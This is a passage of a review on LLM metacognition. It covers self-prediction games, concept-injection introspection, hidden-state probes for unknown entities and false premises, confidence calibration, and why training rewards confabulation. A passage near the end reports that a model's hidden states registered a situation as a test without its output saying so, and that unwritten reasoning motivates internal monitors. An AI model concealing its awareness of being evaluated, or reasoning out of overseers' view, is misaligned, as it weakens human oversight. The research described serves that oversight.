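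The standard of proof explains these conflicts better than the age of the models does, since both the positive and the negative results include 2026 studies. Models often beat chance at predicting their own behavior, and sometimes beat an unrelated model, but the advantage tends to disappear when the comparison is with a similar model or a question about AI in general.

### Games that need no self-report

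Monkeys cannot report how sure they are, so psychologists let them skip trials and check whether they skip the ones they would have failed. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted this idea for models released between early 2024 and August 2025. In his Delegate Game, a model sees a record of a teammate's results, then either answers a question itself or passes it to the teammate, trying to maximise the number the team gets right. Ackerman had already tested each model on the same questions, so he knew which ones it was likely to get wrong.

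A model could do well by passing on questions that look hard to anyone. Ackerman therefore controlled statistically for topic, question length, human difficulty ratings and similar cues. For some models, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. The remaining correlation between a model's earlier success and its decision to answer was at most 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. When he used the spread of the model's earlier token probabilities instead of its success, the best model reached nearly 0.5. Newer models tended to do better on both measures.

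The models often relied on the wrong cues. Several handed questions with numeric answers to their teammate more often than other questions, although they were better than average at the numeric ones. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet used its teammate well enough for the team to outscore both members working alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

Ackerman's second game tests whether a model can tell what it would answer. He showed it a question from the earlier test, told it that its answer had been wrong, and asked for a different one, without revealing what the first answer was. Models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so he also ran a neutral version in which the first response had supposedly been "lost in transmission". The score is

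(change rate in the game − change rate in the neutral version) ÷ (1 − change rate in the neutral version).

A model that changes 20 percent of its answers in the neutral version and 60 percent in the game scores 0.5. The best models scored about 0.5, but some might have done so by picking an implausible option or answering more randomly. Ackerman could rule out these strategies on both sets of multiple-choice questions only for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. These three were not the models that did best at delegating, so anticipating an answer and judging how likely it is to be correct seem to be separate skills.

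The games provide better evidence than self-reports because sounding modest does not help the model in them. But they do not test whether another model could predict the same decisions. Ackerman removed the cues he could think of, but a similar model might have predicted the remaining decisions from cues he missed.

### Predicting success before starting

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks, then had them attempt the tasks. The researchers switched off written reasoning so that the models could not solve a task before making the prediction. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would not. More capable GPT and Llama models were no better at this than less capable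 ones, while successive Claude models improved.

In a second experiment, the models received nine contract offers in a row, each for one programming task, and could accept or decline each offer. Success earned a dollar and failure cost a dollar. The researchers chose the tasks so that a model could solve half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. The models saw the results of their earlier contracts.

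GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts and roughly broke even. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half, and its profits rose. It got no better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, but failure made it stricter about which contracts it accepted. It must have had some ability to tell the tasks apart from the start, because declining contracts at random would not have earned it anything. The models' decisions generally made sense given their estimates, but the estimates were too high.

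Barkan and colleagues also followed ten models through 499 longer software repairs, asking for a new estimate after each step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, even though working on a problem should reveal whether one has understood it. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at predicting the outcome after finishing than after the first step. Models that reasoned in writing did no better than the others. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) also found overconfidence in agents. Their confidence fell over time, but by similar amounts whether they went on to succeed or fail.

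These forecasts are useful for deciding whether to give a model a task, but they do not test for privileged access. An experienced programmer might have predicted the failures just as well from the task descriptions.

### Judgments of learning

Psychologists call a prediction of how well one will remember something a judgment of learning. Huff and Ulakci (2025), in *Judgments of learning distinguish humans from large language models in predicting memory*, collected these judgments for 45 garden-path sentences, which lead the reader into a wrong interpretation. An example is "Because Bill drinks wine is never kept in the house." Most readers first take wine to be what Bill drinks, then find that the rest of the sentence has no subject. Huff and Ulakci put a sentence about either Bill's alcoholism or his love of golf before it.

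In one study, 78 people rated how memorable each garden-path sentence was and were later tested on whether they recognised it. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o also rated each pair of sentences 100 times. People's ratings predicted their memory. When the first sentence of the pair fitted the second, the slope was 0.167 (95 percent confidence interval 0.018 to 0.316). The models' slopes were between 0.013 and 0.045, and none differed significantly from zero.

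Huff and Ulakci compared the models' ratings with what people remembered. They did not test the models' own memory, although Liu and colleagues describe the result in their survey as a failure of models to predict it. Huff and Ulakci acknowledge that people were judging their own memory while the models were judging other people's. The evidence for a difference between people and models is also weaker than it looks, because each model's confidence interval includes the human slope. GPT-4o's interval, for instance, runs from −0.159 to 0.248 in the same condition.

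Huff and Ulakci's garden-path sentences would suit a better experiment. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) found that models of that period misread such sentences in much the same way as people. The best of them, OpenAI's o1-preview, answered 78 percent of comprehension questions correctly. The models Huff and Ulakci tested may therefore have misread some of the sentences they rated, but the researchers did not ask them what the sentences meant or how sure they were of their interpretations.

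### Reports of injected concepts

To check a report about an internal state, a researcher needs to know what the state is. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, arranged this by creating the state himself. He recorded a model's hidden states while it processed a request to talk about a word, such as "bread", and subtracted the average for other words. The difference is a list of numbers, v, that represents the concept. He then added it to the hidden states, h, at one layer while the model worked on something else:

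h′ = h + α × v, where α sets the strength.

In the prompt, the researchers told the model that they might inject "thoughts" into its network and asked whether it noticed one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the injected concept, and then named the concept correctly. A model that mentioned the concept first could have inferred the injection from its own words.

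Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. In one failure, after an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything but still mentioned the ocean: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Without an injection, the standard Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials. To check whether injections simply make a model say yes, Lindsey also asked unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers.

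The explanation in the prompt made a large difference. When Lindsey left it out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20 to 42 percent, but only two of the 50 replies seemed to reflect that concept. The version without the explanation is closer to ordinary use, where a user who wants to know whether a model has misunderstood will not have told it what to look for.

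#### Something unusual, but what?

Other researchers have repeated the experiment on open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used 821 concepts.

| Model | Noticed an injection, best layer | Also named the concept, best layer | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

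When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 75 percent of the time. The wrong guesses were unrelated to the injected concepts. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is, which resembles confabulation in people.

Some of the apparent detection may be a general tendency to answer yes. With one of the most effective settings, Qwen also answered yes in 29 percent of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands. At many layers, it was as likely to answer yes when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked whether it had received one itself. At the best layers, though, it answered yes to the original question more often than to any of the others.

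Singh and colleagues tested whether the models detect the injection itself or only that something is odd. They added trials in which they left the hidden states unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported these trials as injections. When Singh and colleagues added a separate answer option for prompt manipulation, neither model could reliably distinguish the two kinds of manipulation.

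The findings of these studies are more consistent than their titles suggest. Injections often change what models report, in both old and new models, and Lindsey himself stresses that the ability is unreliable and its mechanism may be shallow. The dispute is about what would count as introspection. Singh and colleagues require the model to represent its state as its own. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number in the network got too large would also detect injections, without any such representation.

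Training can make detection much more reliable. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which a little extra training raised the detection rate to as much as 95.5 percent, and the rate of correct naming to 71.2 percent, for concepts that were not in the training data. It is hard to tell from the scores whether the training strengthened an existing ability or added a detector for this one purpose.

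### Judging the input or judging the answer

A model that writes "I don't understand this input" is making a claim about how it has read a text. Few of these experiments required models to make such a claim.

| Experiment | What the model judges | What the researchers compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | What it would reply | Its actual reply |
| Ackerman, Delegate Game | Whether to answer or pass | Its result on an earlier test |
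| Barkan and colleagues | Its chance of completing a task | Whether it completes the task |
| Huff and Ulakci | How memorable a sentence is | What people remember |
| Song and colleagues | Whether a sentence is good English | Its own probabilities |
| Lindsey | Whether it has an injected thought | Whether there was an injection |

Song and colleagues asked about the text itself, but only whether sentences were grammatical, not what they meant. Huff and Ulakci also asked about the text, but only how memorable it would be. In Binder's, Ackerman's and Barkan's experiments, the judgment is about the reply or whether it will succeed. Misreadings can affect the judgments in Ackerman's and Barkan's experiments, since a programmer who misunderstands a specification will write code that fails. But neither a low predicted chance of success nor an abstention shows whether the model finds the specification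 unclear or the programming hard.

Injection experiments concern internal states, but they may have the most direct bearing on strange inputs. Models confuse an injected thought with an odd prompt, which matters to a philosopher. But a user who has pasted a garbled file only needs a warning that something is wrong, and a general sensitivity to oddness could provide one. That sensitivity would not help with the tenant's date from the section on calibration, because "03/04/2027" looks normal to a model that reads it in American order.

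One benchmark does test a judgment about the input. Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, compared people and models on seven tasks in its MetaLoop benchmark. It reports that people's one clear advantage was in detecting when a question needs clarification. This task is closer to noticing a comprehension failure than anything in the table.

Any careful reader can see that "the trial" is ambiguous when a report covers two trials, so a model can spot an unclear question without privileged access. Such access matters more for detecting misreadings of sound text, because they depend on the particular model. Researchers could adapt Binder's test to study this by giving two similar models garden-path sentences, asking what each sentence means, and having both models estimate the chance that the first model read it correctly. If the first model's estimates tracked its misreadings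 better than the second model's did, the first model would have some access to its own comprehension. None of these experiments made that comparison.

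## Measurements inside the network: is there a signal that the model fails to report?

A model that gives a fluent answer to a faulty question may contain no sign of the problem, or it may contain one that does not appear in the reply. The reply looks the same either way. With open models, researchers can inspect the hidden states and alter them to see whether the reply changes.

### Reading hidden states and changing them

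Suppose a researcher wants a probe that detects unanswerable questions. The researcher runs a model on a few hundred questions that people have labelled answerable or unanswerable, and records the hidden state h for each, usually at the last token before the answer. A fitting procedure then chooses a weight for every number in h so that

p(unanswerable) = σ(w · h + b)

comes as close as possible to the labels. The term w · h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability. The test is how well the probe does on new questions. A simpler version uses the difference between the two groups' average hidden states as w.

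A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain something correlated with the labels, but not what that something is. If most of the unanswerable questions were philosophical, a probe could do well by detecting philosophy. The model might also not use the information. To test whether it does, researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of some direction to its hidden states, as Lindsey did when he injected concepts. If the behaviour changes as predicted, and random directions of the same size do not have that effect, the model probably uses that direction. Researchers can also remove a direction from the network and see what the model can no longer do.

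### Names the model recognises

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They dropped the names in between.

They then analysed the hidden state at the last token of each name with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands. Researchers call these directions features, and people can often say what a feature responds to. Each feature got a score:

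separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it.

A feature that is active on 90 percent of known names and 5 percent of unknown ones would score 0.85. The best features were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of name. One responded to "Yellow Submarine" and "12 Angry Men", and another to "Turquoise Submarine", "20 Angry Men" and the misspelt "Michael Joordan".

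These features influence whether the model answers. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. When Ferrando and colleagues removed that feature's direction from the network, refusals became much rarer. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it otherwise refused to discuss. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

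The added direction was about twice as large as the hidden state itself, and steering this strong might produce effects that never occur in normal use. The removal experiment is therefore better evidence that the model relies on the feature when it refuses.

Part of the mechanism can be observed. To recall a fact, later layers of the model draw on the hidden state at the name and carry the relevant information to the end of the question. The "unknown" feature reduces how much they draw on this state, even when the name is famous.

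The same features had much less influence on what the model said about its own knowledge. Gemma tended to answer "yes" when asked "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown?" or the same question about other unknown names, and steering shifted the balance between "yes" and "no" only slightly. So a model can have a signal that helps it refuse and still answer poorly when asked directly about what it knows.

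Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a feature that predicts errors on questions the model does answer. In Gemma 2B, an older chat model, they found one that separated right answers from wrong ones before the model had written anything, with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature activates on sentences about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

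### A default of not answering

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how features influence one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They report finding primitive "metacognitive" circuits that track the extent of the model's knowledge.

According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of this work, Claude by default says it has too little information to answer. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates features for known names, and these suppress the default. "Michael Batkin", a name Claude doesn't know, leaves the default in place, so Claude declines. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, Claude claimed quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

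The same thing can happen without any intervention. Claude may recognise a name but have no other information about the person. If the recognition is strong enough to suppress the default, Claude produces a plausible answer with no facts behind it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the example of Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher whose name may be familiar enough to suppress the default even when Claude lacks the relevant fact.

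Here the model confabulates because an existing check gives the wrong result. The check responds to the person's name rather than to the fact the user asked for. People make a similar mistake when familiar numbers in an arithmetic problem convince them that they remember the answer.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, shows that a model can recognize an entity and still be wrong about it. The post found entity features that several languages share. In Arabic, Gemma confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering with these features still worked on that wrong answer.

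Lindsey and colleagues report that the tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples come from these successes. They trace the connections in a simplified replacement for Claude, then check the main predictions on Claude itself. Their results show that this mechanism operates in some cases, but not what share of Claude's false statements it causes.

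A signal of this kind should help most with unknown names, such as the name of a syndrome that doesn't exist. It offers little protection against a false premise about something famous. For example, recognising the name Moses doesn't reveal the error in a question that puts him on the ark instead of Noah.

### Wrong answers and unanswerable questions

In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) examined whether one signal can indicate both gaps in a model's knowledge and faults in the question. He tested five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on SelfAware, a collection of answerable and unanswerable questions. Most models received 150 questions of each kind. They answered 28 to 42 percent of the answerable ones correctly, so Wagner could compare questions answered correctly, questions answered incorrectly, and unanswerable questions.

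He trained simple classifiers on output confidence and on the hidden state at the end of the prompt. He measured output confidence by the average log probability of the answer's tokens and the spread of probabilities for its first token.

| Source | Right against wrong answers (AUROC) | Answerable against unanswerable questions (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.64 to 0.84 | 0.54 to 0.67 |
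| Hidden state | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.97 to 0.99 |

Wagner found that output confidence was somewhat informative about whether an answer was right, but very little about whether the question was answerable. In Gemma 2 2B, average confidence was 0.77 standard deviations above the mean for correct answers, 0.23 below it for wrong answers and 0.05 below it for answers to unanswerable questions. The model was about as confident when no answer existed as when it got the answer wrong.

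The probe grouped the questions differently, putting those the model answered wrongly with those it answered correctly. This might have been an artefact of training, since both groups were labelled "answerable", so Wagner trained a second probe without any wrongly answered questions. The second probe still separated the wrongly answered questions from the unanswerable ones, with an AUROC of 0.97 or 0.98.

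He also tried a rule that lets a model answer only when both the probe score and the confidence are high enough. The rule was meant to let through at most 15 percent of unanswerable questions and at most half of the wrong answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, it met both limits and kept 75 percent of the correct answers, compared with 31 percent for a rule based on confidence alone. The test set had only 16 correct answers, so the two rules kept 12 and 5 of them, respectively.

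#### What the words alone give away

As a control, Wagner trained a classifier on only the words in each question, without their order or the model's hidden states, and it reached 0.87. Vocabulary alone largely separates SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions because the two sets come from different sources and many of the unanswerable questions are philosophical. This makes the probe's near-perfect scores much less impressive, since much of what it detects may be the type of question.

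Some models could also identify the unanswerable questions when asked. Wagner asked each model whether it could answer a question correctly and used the probability of "yes" as a score. This method reached 0.88 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.81 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.59 to 0.66 for the three Qwen models. Asking Gemma and Llama therefore recovered much of the information, which a system that used only the confidence of their answers would have missed.

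To find out whether the probe had learned anything beyond vocabulary, Wagner tested it on ordinary factual questions about real and invented countries. The probe trained on SelfAware scored 0.76, so part of what it had learned carried over. But the model's output confidence scored 0.90 on the same questions, because the model was less confident when the names were invented. In both people and the model, unfamiliar words affect confidence in a way that familiar-sounding faults do not.

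### False premises in questions from real users

A harder test needs sound and faulty questions that look alike. CREPE, a dataset published in 2023, provides them. Its questions come from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and annotators marked a false premise in about a quarter of them. Wagner gave his five models 500 questions with a false premise and 500 without.

| Method | AUROC across the five models |
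|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.49 to 0.58 |
| Asking whether the model can answer correctly | 0.54 to 0.66 |
| Asking afterwards whether its answer is true | 0.54 to 0.58 |
| Asking whether the question rests on a false premise | 0.43 to 0.67 |
| Word counts | 0.59 |
| Probes trained on CREPE | 0.69 to 0.78 |
| Probe trained on SelfAware | 0.65 to 0.70 |

Word counts now barely distinguish faulty questions from sound ones, and the probes are correspondingly weaker. Output confidence is almost useless. Asking the models directly works better, but they usually answer that the premise is fine. On a scale where 1 means certainly sound, Qwen2.5-7B gave sound questions an average of 0.93 and faulty ones 0.84.

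Wagner concludes that the hidden states contain a signal that no measure of the output matches. However, the comparison favours the probes, which had learned from hundreds of labelled CREPE questions what its annotators count as a false premise. The models had to answer the direct question without any examples. The probe trained on SelfAware had not seen CREPE labels either, and its advantage is small. For four of the models, it scored between 0.65 and 0.70, compared with 0.64 to 0.67 for asking about the premise. The exception is Qwen2.5-3B, which called nearly every question sound when asked and scored below chance. The evidence for unreported knowledge of false premises is therefore modest, and some of the gap might close if the models saw a few examples first.

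#### Telling a model to check, and telling it when

With an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.1 8B did not explicitly challenge any of 120 false premises. When Wagner told it to point out any false assumption instead of answering, it challenged 74 percent of the false premises, but also 57 percent of the sound ones. For example, it denied that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is an antibiotic. The instruction made the model object more often but did not make it much better at distinguishing false premises from sound ones.

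Wagner next used a probe to decide which questions got the instruction. The 35 percent rated most suspicious by the probe got it, and the rest got the ordinary prompt. As a control, he gave the instruction to the same share of questions chosen at random.

| Who gets the instruction | Llama: false premises challenged | Llama: sound questions challenged | Qwen2.5-7B: false premises challenged | Qwen2.5-7B: sound questions challenged |
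|---|---|---|---|---|
| No question | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Every question | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| A random 35% | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| The 35% the probe selects | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

Wagner writes that the probe roughly triples the precision of the challenges. Precision usually means the share of challenges that are justified, and by that definition Llama's rises from about 57 to 75 percent. Both percentages depend on the test containing equal numbers of sound and faulty questions. Of 400 questions from the forum, about 100 would have a false premise. At the rates in the table, Llama would make 74 justified and 171 unjustified challenges if it checked every question, and 42 of each if it checked only the questions selected using the probe. Using the probe would prevent most of the unjustified challenges, but half of the remaining challenges would be unjustified, and more than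 half of the false premises would go unchallenged.

A model can also be right to challenge a premise but correct it wrongly. When every question got the instruction, Llama gave the right correction for 47 percent of the false premises and Qwen for 61 percent, according to an automatic comparison with CREPE's reference corrections. The comparison misses some good corrections that are worded unusually, so the true figures may be higher.

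Using the probe to block questions has an even greater drawback. Wagner set a threshold intended to let the models answer no more than 15 percent of false-premise questions. At that threshold, the models answered only 9 to 27 percent of the sound questions in the held-out set.

### Where stated confidence comes from

If a model has some information about its errors, why does its stated confidence convey so little of it? The model may work out a rating only when asked, or it may form a judgment as it finishes its answer and retrieve it later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these two possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on Gemma 3 27B.

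The prompt contained a question, the model's short answer, a line break, and then a request to rate the answer. A hidden state depends only on the text up to that point, so the state at the line break cannot reflect the request. If that state controls the rating, the model must have formed its judgment before it read the request.

The researchers ran several experiments on this state:

- Steering it towards high or low confidence raised or lowered the rating, while steering the next token did nothing.
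- After they had wiped out the information in the answer's tokens, the rating collapsed. Restoring the original state at the line break brought part of it back.
- Putting the state from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, although the question and the answer stayed the same.

They also blocked information from passing between certain tokens. With a short prompt, cutting the link from the line break to the place where the model writes its rating changed up to 21 percent of the ratings. Cutting the links from the question and the answer to that place changed about 10 percent, no more than a control did. The model evidently gathers information from the answer at the line break and later reads the rating largely from there. The same position mattered in Qwen 2.5 7B and in the reasoning model Magistral Small.

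Kumaran and colleagues argue that this stored judgment is more than a copy of the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10 percent of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38 percent. They suggest that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question.

Although stated confidence is a richer judgment than the answer's average log probability, it was slightly worse at separating right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. Kumaran's commitment study also found that the part of stated confidence unrelated to token probability did not predict whether the answer was correct.

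If the model judges how well an answer fits the question, that would explain why its confidence stays high after a misreading. "March" fits the tenant's question about the lease well once the model has taken "03/04" to mean 4 March.

#### Components that push confidence up

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the network that make confidence ratings too high. They studied Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which answered factual questions and then rated their answers from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced each wrong answer with the right one and left the rest of the conversation unchanged. In some cases, the model then favoured high ratings much less, which means it was more confident in its own wrong answer than in the right one. The researchers used these cases to trace which components produced the difference.

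Most of the effect came from a small set of components in the middle and later layers, and these were largely the same across different sets of questions. Cutting 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections in each model removed 74 to 79 percent of the preference for high ratings. Steering the ten most important components reduced calibration error on one test from 0.49 to 0.11 for Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 for Llama.

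These reductions show that the components affect confidence, but not that the models became better at spotting their errors. A model that is often wrong becomes better calibrated if it lowers every rating. In the example of the three readers, Clara had a calibration error of zero but could not tell which passages she had misunderstood.

The gap between hidden states and stated confidence is clearest in a small model. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that Gemma 3 4B gave almost the highest possible confidence rating to 97.7 percent of its answers, and that these ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.554. Probes of its hidden states on the same answers reached 0.62 to 0.84, depending on the layer and position.

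Cacioli then trained the model to state a confidence based on how often it had got each training question right in ten attempts. This raised the AUROC of its ratings on new questions to 0.774, so the model could learn to report more of the relevant information. But after training, nearly all its ratings were either 5 or 95 percent, and the model's accuracy fell from 57.2 to 49.7 percent. A first version of the experiment had failed because its training set contained hardly any low ratings.

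### Images that the model has but may not use

The Stanford mirage study showed that models describe images nobody sent. A model might also ignore an image it did receive, which is harder to detect because the reply can still be correct. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in the hidden states of Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL.

A single reply doesn't reveal whether the model used the image, so the researchers inferred this by comparing its replies with and without the image. If the model gave the same answer in very similar words both times, they labelled the reply mirage-like. If it said without the image that it could not answer, they labelled its reply with the image genuine. They then reworded each question several times and kept pairs in which one wording produced a mirage-like reply and another a genuine one. Pairing them this way makes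 it harder for a probe to succeed by recognising the topic.

The probes in the table take the model's main hidden states as input. For comparison, the researchers trained a classifier on the text of the replies alone. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Test | Ovis: probe | Ovis: text only | Qwen: probe | Qwen: text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 75.0% | 61.9% | 72.0% | 59.1% |
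| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 65.0% | 57.7% | 57.8% | 54.8% |
| MedXpertQA (medicine) | 68.0% | 66.7% | 57.2% | 45.5% |

The probes do better than the text classifier in every case, sometimes by very little. Another type of probe, which compares hidden states from runs with and without the image, was right 71 to 97 percent of the time on the same pairs. This accuracy is partly a result of how the pairs were labeled. The labels come from comparing the replies in those two runs, and when the replies are nearly identical, the hidden states that produced them tend to be similar too.

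Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages have two causes. Sometimes a model works out the answer from the wording of the question and ignores the image. At other times it acts as if it had seen an image with different content. The probes worked best on the radiology questions, where about 98 percent of the mirage-like replies were to questions that seemed impossible to answer from the text alone. On the other two tests, the share was between 50 and 58 percent. Cleaner test questions would reduce the guessing but would not stop a model from acting on an image it had made up. The researchers present the two causes as a hypothesis because they did not alter the hidden states to test them.

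### Information that researchers can read and the model does not use

A probe can find information that the model does not use. In Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran and colleagues could read whether an answer was correct from many positions in the text, including some where steering had no effect on the rating. Wagner's and Ben-Levi's studies did not steer the models. Their probes show that a developer could build a warning system from the hidden states. It is less clear that the models fail to report something they "know", because the information may be scattered through the network in a form that no later computation uses.

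The evidence of an effect is much stronger for recognised names and stated confidence, but it comes mostly from small open models. The models in Wagner's study have at most 14 billion parameters, and he does not assume that his results hold for much larger ones. The only commercial model tested in these experiments, Claude 3.5 Haiku, is two years old.

The labels also limit what the probes can find. These studies labelled names as unknown, answers as wrong, questions as unanswerable and images as unused. A probe for misread questions would need examples of questions the model had misread, labelled by someone who knew what the questioner meant. Even then, it might find nothing, because a model that never represented the intended reading may carry no signal of uncertainty.

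An alternative is to read the model's interpretation directly from the network. Asking the model how it reached its answer is unreliable. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by estimating the sum on one path and working out the last digit on another, but when asked, it describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a tool trained to translate a model's hidden states into text. One copy of the model describes a hidden state in words, a second copy tries to reconstruct the hidden state from that description, and the pair is rewarded for accurate reconstruction. In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which Claude's hidden states represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention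 this.

This training doesn't directly reward a description for being true, so researchers have to confirm it by other means. Even so, the need to look inside models is growing, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026). Anthropic's interpretability team worries that a model's replies and written reasoning will reveal fewer problems as the model does more of its thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect hidden states directly.

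A tool that translates hidden states into text could help reveal comprehension failures even when the model is not uncertain. If it showed that the model had read "03/04/2027" as 4 March, the tenant would see the mistake at once.

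## Training and incentives: why fluent confabulation persists

Some of the models in the previous section contained information about their errors and still answered confidently. Patients who confabulate have usually lost a working check on what they say, but a model's habits come from its training. Researchers have therefore proposed causes of this behavior at every stage of training, from learning to predict text to learning which replies score well.

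### A next word for every input

A language model can always continue a text, because the softmax formula turns any set of scores into probabilities that add up to 1, whether the input is a clear question or a garbled file. Its training text may also favour answers. Someone who doesn't understand a question on a forum usually moves on without replying, and textbook authors don't write about the things they failed to understand. People therefore probably write "I don't understand" much less often than they think it, though this is a plausible guess and not a measurement.

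In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) doubt that predicting one word at a time causes confabulation. People also speak one word at a time, and "I don't know" is as easy to produce word by word as a false date. In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), they argue that most false statements would remain even if developers removed every error from the training text and added admissions of ignorance.

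### Why a good predictor still makes errors

Their argument compares writing true statements with recognising them. Suppose someone mixes true statements with an equal number of randomly chosen false ones, and sorts them by calling a statement true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues proved that

error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − V/E − δ,

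where V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. If the model gives a false statement a high probability, it will tend to generate it. If it gives true statements too little, the missing probability has to go elsewhere, mostly to false ones.

For example, each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is tiny. If a well-calibrated model misclassifies 30 percent of birthday statements, about 60 percent or more of the birthday statements it generates will be false. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. It rarely misspells words because spelling has patterns it can learn, which let it tell right spellings from wrong ones.

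The same work gives a way to estimate the error rate from the training text alone. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong after this stage. The estimate relies on Alan Turing's idea that the share of things seen only once in a sample indicates how much remains unseen. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) contained an earlier form of the result, which did not include questions or "I don't know" answers.

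The theorem applies to a calibrated predictor of text, and an assistant need not be one. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a system that never states a falsehood by having it look up a fixed set of questions in a database, do sums with a calculator and say "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem therefore explains why false statements appear in the first stage of training, but not why they survive the later stages.

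It also applies less to faulty inputs than to facts. No pattern connects strangers' birthdays, but blank images have much in common, and so do questions with a missing number. A model could learn to recognise such inputs from examples, as the vision model that Ahmed and colleagues trained did with black images. A shortage of "I can't read this" in the training text could therefore matter more for these inputs than for birthdays.

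### Scoring that makes guessing pay

Developers judge their models by test scores, and most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Under this scoring, a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns an average of 0.1 points, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" scores zero, a model with probability p of being right can expect

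p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 60 percent sure would then score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average and should abstain, while one that is 80 percent sure would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and should answer.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. In the exception, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real users from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a fair reply with problems such as factual errors gets a 5 or 6, and one that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way gets a 3 or 4. A reply of "I don't know" could therefore score below one with invented facts.

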